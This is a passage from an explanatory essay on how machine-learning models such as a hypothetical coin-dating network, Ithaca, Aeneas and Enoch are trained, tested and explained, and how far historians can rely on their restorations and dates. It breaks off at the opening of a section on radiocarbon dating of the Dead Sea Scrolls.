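# How machine-learning models shape historical and archaeological interpretation, and whether their reasoning can be scrutinised

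## From a trained model to a claim about the past

In machine learning, a computer fits a calculation, called a model, to examples instead of following rules written by a person. Historians, archaeologists and philologists now use models to restore damaged inscriptions, classify pottery and bones, and search for sites in aerial images. One model, Enoch, estimates the age of the Dead Sea Scrolls from their handwriting. Scholars then use these outputs in historical arguments. If they redate a manuscript to a different century, they also change their claims about who could have written or read it.

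How far scholars can rely on such an argument depends on whether the output is right, whether anyone can find out what in the evidence produced it, and whether someone outside the project can challenge the claim. An argument can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a correct date may come from a calculation that nobody can follow, or a team may publish all the code for a program that returns wrong dates.

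### Training a model to date coins

Suppose a kingdom struck silver coins between 250 and 50 BC, each with the king's head on the front. A minority also have the year on the back. A team of coin specialists wants a model that can date a coin from a photograph of its portrait.

The team first gathers 6,000 photographs from three museums and some auction catalogues. Museums hold what collectors bought, and collectors prefer sharp, handsome pieces, so worn coins and dull provincial issues are scarce in the set. The team also decides to use only the portrait side, which keeps the task simple but leaves out the lettering and mint marks that a numismatist would normally weigh.

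Each photograph then needs a label, the answer the model should return. For 1,200 coins, the label is the year stamped on the back. For the other 4,800, the team copies dates from a 1930s catalogue, whose author ordered the undated coins by assuming that engraving grew coarser as the kingdom declined. Four-fifths of the labels therefore depend on that assumption, and the data file does not distinguish them from the stamped years.

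Training comes next. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the procedure for neural networks, the type of model behind most recent tools for images and text. A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it (a₁, a₂ and so on) by weights, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

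output = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The brightness of each pixel goes into the first layer and a date comes out of the last. The weights typically start at random, so the first dates are nonsense. A loss function L measures how far each returned date f(x) lies from the label y, and the training program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average loss over the n training coins:

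average loss = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Choosing a loss function is a technical step that involves a historical judgement. If the team sorts the coins into decades and counts every wrong decade as one error, dating a coin a century off counts the same as dating it to the neighbouring decade. If the team squares the error in years, an error of five years adds 25 to the loss and an error of fifty adds 2,500, so training favours cautious dates near the middle of the range. Many archaeological projects also save effort by starting with a network already trained on everyday photographs and adding their own examples only at the end. Pictures of animals and furniture have therefore shaped many of the weights before the network is trained on any coins.

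Before training, the team set aside 1,000 of the 6,000 coins as held-out data for testing the model. For 900 of them, the model's date falls within ten years of the label. Someone has to decide whether that is accurate enough. If it is not, the team changes settings, such as the number of layers, and trains the model again. Each retest on the same 1,000 coins makes the test a little less independent, because the team ends up choosing settings that happen to suit those coins.

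Finally, the team applies the model to 40 undated coins from a mint at a river port and gets dates between 150 and 140 BC. A historian writes, "The mint at the river port outlived the invasion of 170 BC by at least twenty years." Besides relying on the model's dates, the historian has assumed that the port's coins resemble the training coins closely enough for the ten-year margin to apply, that its engravers kept up with changes at the capital, and that the port struck these coins itself.

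### How a good score can mislead

The figure of 900 in 1,000 measures how often the model agrees with the labels on photographs much like those used in training, and it can be high for bad reasons.

Ancient mints struck coins from engraved dies, and one die could produce thousands of coins with the same portrait, including any slip of the engraver's tool. If a team splits its coin photographs at random, coins from the same die end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by matching dies, which doesn't help with a coin from a die it hasn't seen. This problem is called data leakage, because test items or near copies of them have leaked into the training data. The team can prevent it by keeping all the coins from one die in the same set, but a numismatist has to identify the dies first.

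A model can also go wrong by relying on a spurious cue. Suppose one museum owns most of the early coins and photographs them on grey card, while another owns most of the late ones and uses black cloth. A model can then date the coins by the background, which has no bearing on their age. It will still do well on held-out photographs from the same two museums, so that test cannot expose the problem. The failure appears only with photographs from elsewhere, such as those an excavator took at the river port.

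Circularity is harder to remove. Suppose the team notices that the coins the model dates late have coarser engraving, and publishes this as new evidence of a decline in craftsmanship. The 1930s cataloguer had already assumed that decline when dating the coins, and the model learned to reproduce those dates. Even a perfect score would not remove the problem, because the score measures agreement with the catalogue. The team could report a separate score for the 200 or so held-out coins that carry a stamped year, since their dates don't depend on the catalogue. However, this would test the model only on mints and reigns whose coins carry stamped years.

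### Learned representations and opacity

Before estimating a date, the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, perhaps 512 of them, called the learned representation. Numismatists describe a portrait in shared terms, such as the tie of the diadem or the hook of the nose, but entry 217 in the list has no such name. Training shaped it to lower the loss, and it may respond to curls, shadows and scratches together, while the hook of the nose may be spread over fifty other entries. Training the network again from different random weights may well produce a different list for the same coin.

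Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls this condition representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that if no one can tell how a model accounts for a phenomenon, researchers also lack control over its outputs. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished function encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training produced that function. Learning opacity affects even designers who can record every weight at every step. Stein and Raidl attribute it to the training process, in which the outcome is sensitive to the starting weights and the choice of examples, and each adjustment affects the next. The historian's difficulty is mainly prediction opacity, because she wants to know which features of the portrait led to the date of 145 BC.

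The phrase "black box" also covers conditions that have little to do with this. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026), a philosophical study of machine learning in radio astronomy, reviews several of them, including three distinguished by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, namely secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the calculation. COMPAS, a program that United States courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is closed because a company owns it, although its documentation suggests that the method is not too complex to follow. If a company had built the coin model and kept it private, publishing it would end the secrecy. If the numismatist cannot read code, a colleague or a course can help.

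Scale alone does not make a model's reasoning hard to understand. ResNet, a family of image networks common in archaeology, has versions with around 50 million weights that perform some ten billion operations to classify a single picture. No one could check that by hand, but the same is true of the average weight of ten billion coins, and everybody understands what an average is. The coin model lacks a description at a level between the single multiplication and the finished date, where a numismatist could say that the result depends on the diadem. Releasing all the weights and code does not provide one.

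*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) connects the worry about opacity to the ordinary practice of justifying decisions. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan wants reasons, not a causal history of the circuits. On this account, people want a degree of justification that falls short of full transparency. For the coin model, a scholar would need the kind of grounds that one numismatist accepts from another.

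### Four kinds of explanation

Tenzer, Pistilli and colleagues (2024), in *Debating AI in Archaeology*, distinguish two approaches to explaining models to users. Developers can build a model that people can follow from the start, or use a separate procedure to explain the output of a model that people cannot follow. Saliency maps, retrieved parallels and written reasons are usually examples of the second approach, and each gives a historian different information.

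A team that chooses interpretable design would have numismatists measure a handful of features, such as the length of the neck and the number of diadem ties, and fit a short formula or a small tree of yes-or-no questions to the dates. Anyone could then retrace how the model dated a given coin to 145 BC and object to a particular step. But as Tenzer and colleagues note, simplicity limits what such models can do, and a tree stays readable only while it has few branches. A readable formula would also reproduce any errors in the dates of the 1930s catalogue, just as a network would.

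A saliency map colours the photograph according to how strongly each part affected the output. One way to make it is to calculate how much the date would shift if each pixel changed slightly. A related method, LIME, which *Beyond transparency* (2025) gives as an example, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on inputs similar to a single case. These maps are good at catching spurious cues. If the black cloth is bright and the king's face is dark, for example, something is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that the model used relevant features. A bright patch over the eye doesn't show whether the model responded to the eye's shape, the wear on the eyelid or the angle of the lamp. Tenzer and colleagues report a further criticism, that after-the-fact explanations may not correspond closely to what the model did. A partial check is to cover the bright areas and run the model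 again; if the date hardly changes, the map was misleading.

With retrieved parallels, the program returns the training coins whose representations are closest to the new coin's. This suits historians, who have long argued from parallels. A numismatist can look up the five closest coins and reject two because their dates rest only on the catalogue. But the numismatist can't tell from the list in what respect the coins are alike, because the program measures closeness as a distance between sets of unlabelled numbers. Unless the program computes the new coin's date directly from the retrieved coins, they may have had little effect on it.

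Large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, can generate reasons in fluent prose. For a river-port coin, a model might generate a sentence saying that the heavy diadem and shallow relief point to the 140s. A reader can check whether the diadem is heavy and whether heavy diadems appear on coins stamped with years from that decade, and can check the relief in the same way. If these claims hold, the argument has some merit, whatever its origin. But the sentence is also generated text, not a record of the calculation that produced the date, and the model could generate an equally fluent case for the 190s.

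### Does opacity matter if someone checks the result?

Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, in which a researcher arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which the researcher shows that it holds. A dream may suggest a hypothesis, because the dream is not part of the evidence for it. One argument treats opaque models the same way. For example, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested a real connection. The mathematicians worked out which inputs mattered most, framed a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof does not use the network, so the network's opacity does not weaken the theorem.

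Archaeologists could use the coin model in the same way. Its dates would give them a reason to dig at the river port. If they found a coin from that mint sealed beneath a floor of known date, that coin would be the evidence for the historical claim.

Some philosophers go further and accept opaque methods as direct support for results. Computational reliabilism holds that researchers may believe an algorithm's output if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time, just as people trusted microscopes without a full theory of them. *Beyond transparency* contrasts this view with seeking justification inside the algorithm, as those who demand transparency do. Doboszewski and Elder reach a conditional version of the same conclusion for images of black holes. They argue that scientists should trust machine learning there only where other methods provide independent checks, and they see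 little need to press for explainable models where such checks exist. They find a more serious problem in an earlier step, the simulations of hot plasma whose behaviour researchers do not fully understand. The 1930s catalogue plays a similar role for the coins.

This condition is hard to meet in history. A model's track record covers only the circumstances in which it was compiled, and scholars tend to want a model most where independent dates are missing. Radio astronomers can run several imaging methods on the same data, but a historian with 40 undated coins and no excavation has only the model, the catalogue used to train it, and her own judgement, which she probably learned from the same catalogue.

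The archaeologist Jeremy Huggett raises a different objection, which independent testing does not answer. In his work on algorithmic agency, he argues that a device has agency in a modest sense, even without intentions, if it affects what people go on to do and decide. He suggests that automated classification moves archaeology from forming and testing hypotheses towards finding patterns and reacting to them, and that it reduces many uncertain weightings to one confident-looking value. He accepts that archaeologists can use cameras and surveying instruments without knowing how they work inside, but he thinks that examining only inputs, outputs and use is insufficient for systems that take over recognition and judgement. He also expects a drift in which tools that began by assisting specialists can end up replacing them. Gattiglia (2025), in *Managing Artificial Intelligence in Archeology.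 An overview*, likewise wants archaeologists to debate how these systems classify and to approach them sceptically.

Relying on the model could narrow the study of the coins even if nothing false were published. Cataloguers might stop recording the lettering because the model does not use it. Researchers might publish only the coins with confident dates. Younger scholars might ask which decade a coin belongs to but seldom ask whether decades are the right unit.

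AGNES, a search engine for Dutch archaeological reports described by Tenzer and colleagues, illustrates the difference between the two positions. It uses machine learning to recognise periods, artefacts and place names across about 200,000 documents. In one study it helped researchers find 30 per cent more early medieval cremations than were previously known from the literature. The defence from discovery works well for these finds, because anyone can open a report and check whether the cremation is there. But it doesn't cover cremations that the search missed, since independent testing can only rule out bad suggestions among those the system makes. If the misses cluster in one region or one style of report-writing, the map of early medieval burial will have a gap that looks like a real feature of the period.

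Defenders of opaque models can reply that older tools did this too. The 1930s catalogue influenced what numismatists noticed for decades before anyone trained a network on it. Huggett grants much of the point, observing that archaeologists take radiocarbon dating and their own excavation habits largely on trust, and that experts often struggle to explain their judgements. A numismatist who says that a portrait "looks late" may be right nine times in ten and still be unable to list her grounds. Demanding a complete account from the model while accepting a feeling from her would apply two different standards.

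A numismatist's colleagues can test her by giving her coins with the stamped year covered and counting her mistakes, and they can test the coin model the same way. They can also point out a detail she overlooked and ask whether it changes her mind. They cannot do this with the model, because its only input is a photograph. Numismatists also learn from different teachers and tend to make different errors, whereas twenty museums that install the same model will all make the same mistake about the same coin.

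## Restoring and dating Greek and Latin inscriptions: Ithaca and Aeneas

Epigraphers study inscriptions, which are texts cut or scratched on stone, metal and pottery. Before a historian can use a damaged inscription as evidence, an epigrapher usually has to restore the missing letters, decide where it came from and estimate its date. Radiocarbon dating does not work on stone, so epigraphers base these decisions largely on parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording whose place or date scholars already know.

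Google DeepMind, an AI company, worked with university classicists to build Ithaca (2022), which restores and dates ancient Greek inscriptions, and Aeneas (2025), which does the same for Latin. Both include aids that should help historians see what an answer is based on.

### What goes in and what comes out

A user gives Ithaca a Greek text with a hyphen for each missing letter. Ithaca returns 20 possible restorations, ranked by probability. It also gives a probability that the text came from each of 84 regions of the ancient world and from each decade between 800 BC and AD 800. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Athenian inscription with six letters missing. Ithaca's first suggestion correctly completed the word *symmachia* ("alliance"). Below it were *ekklesia* ("assembly") and *proxenia*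 (a formal tie between a city and a foreigner). All three words are typical of Athenian decrees, so the epigrapher can use the sense of the passage to choose between them.

Aeneas gives the same kinds of answer for Latin, with 62 Roman provinces in place of the Greek regions, and adds a ranked list of parallel inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it can also fill gaps of unknown length and accept a photograph of the inscription. It uses the photograph only to choose the province. It estimates dates from the wording alone, not from the shapes of the letters, which epigraphers often rely on for dating. Ryan Whalen of the news site The Debrief reports that only 5 per cent of the model's 176,861 inscriptions come with a photograph.

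### Inside Ithaca

Assael and colleagues started from the Packard Humanities Institute's online collection of 178,551 transcribed Greek inscriptions. They removed duplicates, very short texts and texts without a usable date, which left 78,608. Dates were written in forms such as "ca. 100 a.?" and "late 7th/6th", and about 40 per cent of the collection had no date that a program could process. The training set therefore consists of inscriptions that scholars had felt able to date, but users may most want help with the others.

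Ithaca starts by representing each letter of a text as a list of numbers that encodes the letter, the word it belongs to and its position. The vocabulary contains 35,884 words. Damaged and rare words share a single "unknown" marker, so the model can use only their letters.

These lists pass through eight layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each layer updates the list for every letter by mixing in numbers from other positions in the text, and training determines how much each position contributes. So a magistrate's name at the top of a decree can affect the restoration of a gap near the bottom. After the last layer, every letter position has a list of 2,048 numbers.

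Three small networks, called heads, turn these lists into answers. The restoration head takes the list at each missing position and gives every possible letter a score. The region and date heads take only the list at a marker that the program puts in front of the text. In each case a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

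Because the letters in a gap depend on one another, the program fills in the most probable letter first, recalculates the probabilities for the rest, and keeps the 100 best partial restorations as it goes.

To train the restoration head, the team hid random stretches of text, up to half of an inscription at a time, and used the hidden letters as labels. For dates, they spread each label evenly over its range. If an editor placed an inscription between 300 and 250 BC, the label q gives a probability of 20 per cent to each of five decades, and the loss measures how far the model's probabilities p differ from that flat shape, adding over all decades d:

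date loss = Σ q(d) × log[q(d) / p(d)]

The editor may have thought 280 BC far more likely than 255 BC, but the label does not record this. Ithaca may therefore produce a broad spread of dates because similar texts have vague labels, even when the inscription contains good evidence for a narrower date.

The team then combined the losses, with weights that an automated search selected:

total loss = 3 × restoration + 2 × region + 1.25 × date + 0.01 × sentence order

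The last term is for an extra task, detecting shuffled sentences. All four terms adjust the same eight layers, so the numbers representing a text reflect its likely date and place as well as its wording.

Aeneas also has a shared transformer with separate heads. These parts can be used separately. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), which deals with Latin notarial documents, reuses only the transformer and the restoration head.

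### Saliency maps and retrieved parallels

Ithaca offers saliency maps for its restorations, regions and dates. Assael and colleagues name the technique without giving a formula, but the usual method for text is a variant of the one for photographs. A letter cannot change slightly in the way a pixel can, but the list of numbers eᵢ that stands for it can. The program calculates how quickly the probability p of the chosen answer changes as eᵢ changes, and colours the letter according to the size of that rate:

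saliency of letter i = ‖∂p/∂eᵢ‖

Ithaca dated one Athenian inscription to 413 BC, within the historians' range of 414–413. The saliency map highlighted the name Nikias and the word for "generals". Nikias was a commander in the Athenian expedition to Sicily, which the inscription concerns, and an epigrapher would also use his name to date it. The word for "generals" could help date the text through either its meaning or its spelling, and the map cannot show which one affected the result. The transcription keeps the old Athenian spelling *strategois*, with an epsilon where later texts have an eta, and Athens officially gave up that spelling in 403 BC. A historian could test the effect of the spelling by changing the epsilon to an eta and running Ithaca again.

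More than a thousand inscriptions from Delphi record the freeing of slaves, and Ithaca is especially accurate on texts with their vocabulary. The map for one of these inscriptions highlighted words such as "free" that mark the type of document. Ithaca may therefore have chosen Delphi because most surviving documents of this type come from there, without using anything specific to Delphi. A test on similar documents from other cities would show how often this leads to a wrong answer.

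Aeneas also retrieves parallels, which it ranks by how close their learned representations are to that of the inscription. A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, equals 1 when two of these lists of numbers, u and v, point in the same direction:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A parallel is more useful to an epigrapher than a coloured word because she can read it, look up its edition and cite it. However, she should be careful about using its date to support the one Aeneas predicts. Google DeepMind describes the list of numbers Aeneas uses to find parallels as a fingerprint that includes when and where a text came from. If Aeneas dates an inscription to about AD 200, its closest parallels will therefore tend to have similar dates, and their agreement adds little. The parallels become evidence when they share a rare phrase with the inscription and their own dates are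 based on something firmer, such as the names of the consuls.

### Scores on hidden letters

Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca on artificial gaps because the missing text in most real ones is unknown. They hid between one and ten letters in undamaged passages of held-out inscriptions and compared Ithaca's suggestions with the original letters. Its first suggestion was exactly right in 61.8 per cent of cases, and the correct text was in its top 20 in 78.3 per cent. Pythia, the team's earlier model, scored 32.6 and 53.9 per cent.

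Ithaca named the correct region for 70.8 per cent of the test inscriptions. Its dates were an average of 29.3 years from the scholars' range, but the median was only 3 years, so a minority of dates must be far off. Five people who dated inscriptions only from the personal names in them were off by 144.4 years on average. The team measured Ithaca's error from the average of its date distribution to the nearest end of the scholars' range, and counted any average inside the range as no error. An inscription whose range spans a century is therefore easy to date correctly. This definition also matters because the developers of Enoch later compared their model's error with Ithaca's.

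Two teams with rival models have since tested Ithaca. *Stoicheia* (Cullhed and Thörn Cleland, 2026) reports Ithaca's results on 3,000 new gaps in its original test inscriptions and on six inscriptions that scholars edited after it was trained. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different collection, *Inscriptiones Graecae*, and includes real gaps that editors had filled by conjecture.

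| Test of Ithaca | First suggestion matches | Match in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Assael and colleagues: 1–10 hidden letters | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Cullhed and Thörn Cleland: same test inscriptions, new gaps | 63.0% | 74.9% |
| Cullhed and Thörn Cleland: six newly edited inscriptions | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| McGovern and colleagues: 1–20 hidden letters, other collection | 17.8% | 24.1% |
| McGovern and colleagues: real gaps, compared with the editor | 19.4% | 41.6% |

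The rerun on the original test inscriptions supports the published accuracy. The other results suggest that users should not expect the same accuracy on other inscriptions, but these results call for caution because six inscriptions are a small sample and McGovern and colleagues describe some of their figures as provisional. To prevent leakage, they also excluded every inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with the Packard collection. Official decrees repeat long formulas word for word, so this filter probably removed many of the texts on which Ithaca does best.

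McGovern and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated accuracy because very short gaps, which editors can fill unaided, dominated the average. This does not explain Ithaca's 61.8 per cent, because Assael and colleagues had scored each gap length from one to ten letters separately and given all ten scores equal weight. The criticism applies better to the ten-letter limit, because in the tests by McGovern and colleagues the older models' accuracy fell towards zero somewhere between 8 and 14 letters.

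Researchers also disagree about how closely artificial gaps resemble real damage. *Logion* (2023), a project on errors in Greek manuscripts, treats real gaps as effectively random portions of missing text. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that artificial gaps are not real damage and that nobody should take their error rates as a forecast for an arbitrary document. Damage may well be random with respect to meaning, but a break along one edge can remove the ends of twenty lines in a row, and the letters beside it are often worn. The model then has less context than in a test with one neat gap in a well-preserved passage.

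Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026), in *Ithaca Revisited*, asked whether a specialised model is still necessary now that general language models can handle Greek. Ithaca performed substantially better than GPT-5, which received retrieved examples with each task. They also found systematic strengths and weaknesses when they analysed Ithaca's performance by the length and position of the gap and by the inscription's region and topic. A historian restoring a decree needs to know the accuracy for gaps like hers, which an average such as 61.8 per cent does not show. Newer general models have replaced GPT-5, but a specialised model still performed better when McGovern and colleagues ran tests on papyri. Their own specialised model filled 45 per cent of the gaps correctly at the first attempt, against 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, the best general model they tried.

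### Trials with historians

Assael and colleagues also tested whether Ithaca helps people restore inscriptions. They gave inscriptions with hidden letters to two graduate students of ancient history, each with seven years of training. The students could search the training set for parallels, and made an average of 50 restorations in two hours. They got 25.3 per cent exactly right without Ithaca and 71.7 per cent when they could see its top 20 suggestions, which is more than Ithaca's first choice alone got right.

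The students seem to have improved on the model by picking the right restoration from its suggestions. If the right answer was in the model's top 20 about as often as in the full test, 78.3 per cent of the time, the students picked it out in roughly nine out of ten cases where it was available. Recognising a good restoration seems to have been much easier for them than thinking of one in a couple of minutes. Assael and colleagues say that the two students don't represent all historians and that the trial is not a direct contest between people and the model, because epigraphers normally have the stone and its historical setting to work with. The *Logion* project adapted the design and also found that a model's suggestions improved human performance.

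The trial of Aeneas was larger, with 23 historians working on 60 inscriptions from the test set. AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025) reports that they ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. They first restored, dated and placed the texts on their own, then did so with either Aeneas's parallels alone or its parallels and predictions together.

The two figures that news reports repeated most often measure the historians' opinions. In 90 per cent of cases, the historians judged the parallels Aeneas retrieved a useful starting point for further research. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* said only that historians found Aeneas useful in 90 per cent of cases, which sounds like a judgement of its answers. Jason Colavito, a sceptic whom Whalen interviewed, pointed out that the developers do not call the results definitive or even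 accurate. The other figure, 44 per cent, is the average rise in the historians' confidence in their own work on the main tasks.

Accuracy also rose. ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* reports that the character error rate fell from 39 per cent when historians worked alone to 21 per cent when they had Aeneas's predictions. This rate is the number of single-letter corrections needed to turn a restoration into the right answer, divided by the length of the gap. Historians with predictions also did better than Aeneas alone. Google DeepMind reports that the best overall results came from historians who used both parallels and predictions.

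These averages do not show whether the historians became confident about the right answers. Confidence could rise by an average of 44 per cent if historians gained confidence when the model's suggestions were correct and lost some when they were wrong, but also if they trusted the model too much and gained confidence either way. Aeneas's help always came after a first attempt, so part of the improvement may come from having more time with the material. A group that made a second attempt without Aeneas would show how much.

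### Editors' restorations in the training data

Editors print their restorations in square brackets. Epigraphers call the mistake of treating such text as if it had survived "history from square brackets". Assael and colleagues kept the editors' restorations in Ithaca's training data so that the model would have more text to learn from.

Suppose a formula survives on ten stones, and editors have restored it on thirty more because of those ten. A careful historian would count only the ten surviving examples, but Ithaca's training data contain all forty, and all forty will affect the probability it assigns to the formula in a new gap. Citing that high probability in support of the thirty restorations would be circular, because the restorations helped produce it.

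Assael and colleagues reply that the charge of circularity would hold only if they claimed that Ithaca finds a single objectively true answer. They present it as an aid to the inductive reasoning that epigraphers already practise, and its restorations as suggestions for a scholar to weigh. On this view, earlier conjectures are legitimate training material because they are the kind of result that Ithaca should produce. The argument works for a list of suggestions, and a scholar who finds independent reasons for one of them is not reasoning circularly. But it does not justify treating Ithaca's agreement with an editor as confirmation that the editor was right. In one demonstration, the team used Ithaca to restore all 378 missing letters of an Athenian inscription and counted 45 mistakes, against 74 for Pythia. They counted any departure from a respected modern edition as a mistake, so the count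 measures disagreement with its editors.

The main accuracy score avoids this problem because the letters hidden in that test survive on the stone. Dates are different because their labels come from scholars, who often relied partly on the wording of the text, which Ithaca also uses.

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland object most strongly to using Ithaca on inscriptions it was trained on, which make up about 80 per cent of the corpus. If a scholar asks for an alternative to an old restoration of one of these inscriptions, the old restoration has helped to shape the answer. To avoid this, they trained ten versions of their own model, each without a different tenth of the documents, so that scholars can choose a version that was not trained on the inscription or papyrus they are studying. This excludes the old restoration of that text from the training data, but not the editorial habits in the other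 nine-tenths.

McGovern and colleagues provide some evidence on how far editors' restorations should be the standard. They took real gaps in inscriptions where their model's first choice differed from the published text, and showed both readings to specialists without saying which was which. The specialists preferred the editor's reading in 56 per cent of judgements and the model's in 20 per cent, and rated the two equal in 17 per cent. The specialists could judge only plausibility, because no one knows the true text.

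### The disputed Athenian decrees

Assael and colleagues made their boldest historical claim about a group of decrees from fifth-century Athens. The decrees regulate Athens's relations with its subject allies, and historians use them to decide when the city began to treat its alliance as an empire. The inscriptions use an older form of the letter sigma, with three bars. By convention, no Athenian public document with this form could be later than 446/5 BC, which put the decrees in the middle of the century. Other historians date many of them to the 420s, during the long war with Sparta.

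The labels in the Packard collection followed the old convention. The team removed the disputed decrees from the data, trained Ithaca on the rest, and then used it to date them. The predicted dates averaged 421 BC, and none was earlier than 433. For the decree of Kleinias on the collection of tribute, the old convention gives 448/7, recent scholarship 425/4 and Ithaca 424. For the decree about the city of Chalcis, the dates are 446/5, 424/3 and 420, in the same order. Over the whole group, the old labels differ from the revised dates by 27 years on average, and Ithaca's dates differ by 5.

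Ithaca works from transcriptions in which every sigma looks the same, so the disputed shape of the letter could not have influenced the result directly. The wording of the decrees must therefore resemble training texts with later dates, which is modest evidence for a later date.

However, the procedure may have favoured late dates. Removing the disputed decrees from the training data was necessary, because otherwise Ithaca could have reproduced their labels, but it also removed imperial decrees with early labels. If few early examples remained, Ithaca would tend to give any such decree a late date. The two chronologies also differ by roughly as much as Ithaca's average error of 29 years, though most of its errors are far smaller. The team could examine both problems by holding out Athenian decrees that certainly belong to the 450s or 440s. If Ithaca dated those correctly, its late dates for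 the disputed decrees would be much stronger evidence.

Historians had better evidence for the late dates before Ithaca existed. The historian Harold Mattingly had challenged the rule about the sigma since the 1960s, and the early dates fitted badly with what ancient writers report about Athenian policy. In 1990, researchers used enhanced photographs and a laser to examine a worn decree about an alliance with the Sicilian city of Egesta. The decree has the three-bar sigma, and they confirmed a date of 418 BC instead of 458. One such inscription refutes the rule that the three-bar sigma was never used after 446/5, and anyone who disagrees can argue about the marks on the stone. It doesn't prove that every other decree in the group is late. Historians still need arguments from each of those texts, and Ithaca's saliency maps could at most direct them to phrases worth checking.

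### Two peaks for the Res Gestae

The *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* is the emperor Augustus's own account of his achievements, displayed on bronze pillars in Rome and in copies around the empire. Near the end, Augustus says he was in his seventy-sixth year when he wrote it, which dates the writing to AD 13 or 14, shortly before he died. Historians disagree about how much of the text he had drafted earlier.

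Aeneas produced a distribution of possible dates with a small peak between 10 and 1 BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20. Google DeepMind presents this as a quantitative picture of the scholarly debate, because the peaks match the two main hypotheses. The company attributes the result to subtle features of the language and to the official titles and monuments mentioned in the text.

The two peaks are weaker evidence about how the *Res Gestae* was composed than this suggests. Aeneas could produce two peaks even if Augustus wrote the whole text in AD 14, because an account of a long career mentions titles and buildings from several decades. The heights of the peaks reflect the date labels of inscriptions with similar wording, not how many historians support each view. The developers could test whether career summaries produce two peaks by running Aeneas on epitaphs that list the posts an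 official held over thirty or forty years. If it often gives two peaks for epitaphs with a single known date, the two peaks for the *Res Gestae* are not evidence for or against an early draft.

The parallels Aeneas found led to another claim about the *Res Gestae*. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* reports that the text shares subtle features of language with Roman legal documents. A Latinist can compare the documents and judge whether the shared phrases are distinctive or simply the normal Latin of public business, without knowing how Aeneas found the parallels.

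### An objection from the Mainz altar

*The emperor's new clothes*, a blog post from December 2025, criticises one of the showcase examples in the Aeneas paper, an inscribed altar from Mainz, in Germany. A Roman soldier on the staff of a provincial governor set up the altar, and the inscription names the consuls of AD 211. Aeneas returned the correct province and an average date of AD 214. The blogger says that any student could find the exact year in an online database. He or she adds that the altar is undamaged, so it shows none of the problems Aeneas is meant to solve.

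Choosing a dated stone is defensible, since developers can check an answer only if they already know it. The three-year difference means little, because Aeneas assigns probabilities to decades, and if it put all the probability on AD 210–220, the average would fall near 215. But the inscription contains a precise date that every epigrapher can read, and Aeneas turned it into a less precise one.

The blogger's comments on restoration are more damaging. The developers deleted two words, *loci pro*, and used Aeneas to fill the gap before *salute* ("for the health of"). Aeneas ranked the right answer second, behind a suggestion that left the gap blank and made the sentence meaningless. Yet *pro* was easy to predict, since the blogger found it directly before *salute* in 2,920 of 2,976 cases in a large database of Latin inscriptions. A search for the goddesses' unusual name would also find Aeneas's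 best parallel, another altar from Mainz with almost the same dedication.

Google DeepMind has described the architecture of Aeneas and released the code and the dataset, although the post also complains that the developers don't reveal how it works. But an epigrapher who has all of these must still guess, as the blogger did, whether Aeneas listed the other altar from Mainz first because of the name of the goddesses, the phrase about health or the soldier's rank.

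Google DeepMind offers the model's output as suggestions and starting points, so one weak restoration does not refute its claims. An experiment could test the objection about ordinary searches. Historians would work on the same damaged inscriptions under the same time limit, half with Aeneas and half with a good database and some practice in searching it. The difference between the groups would show how much the learned representations add to tools that epigraphers already understand.

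## Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls from handwriting: Enoch

The Dead Sea Scrolls are about a thousand Jewish manuscripts, mostly in fragments, from caves at Qumran and other sites in the Judaean desert. They include the oldest copies of the Hebrew Bible. Scribes wrote them between the fourth century BC and the second century AD, but hardly any recorded a date, so scholars have mostly dated the scrolls by palaeography, the study of ancient handwriting. *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (Popović, Dhali and colleagues, 2025) presents Enoch, a model that estimates dates from the shapes of the pen strokes, whereas Ithaca uses only the wording.

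### The gap between the dated manuscripts

A palaeographer dates a manuscript by comparing it with dated writing in a similar hand. Dated Aramaic documents survive from the fourth century BC, and dated Hebrew and Aramaic ones from the first and second centuries AD. Most of the scrolls date from the period in between, and the only fully dated text that survives from that period is a potsherd of 176 BC from Maresha.

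The American scholar Frank Moore Cross filled the gap with a sequence of styles known as Archaic, Hasmonaean and Herodian. He dated Hasmonaean hands to about 150–50 BC and Herodian ones from about 30 BC. Both styles are named after ruling dynasties, and assumptions about political history also influenced the dates. Cross relied on inscriptions on tombs and other objects to date the sequence. In a preprint of their article, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2024) object that these inscriptions have no firm dates either. One is on the Benei Hezir tomb in Jerusalem, which the archaeologist Nahman Avigad first dated to the mid-second century BC from its architecture. He later dated the inscription by its handwriting and changed the tomb's date to match, so using the tomb to date handwriting is circular.

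### New radiocarbon dates

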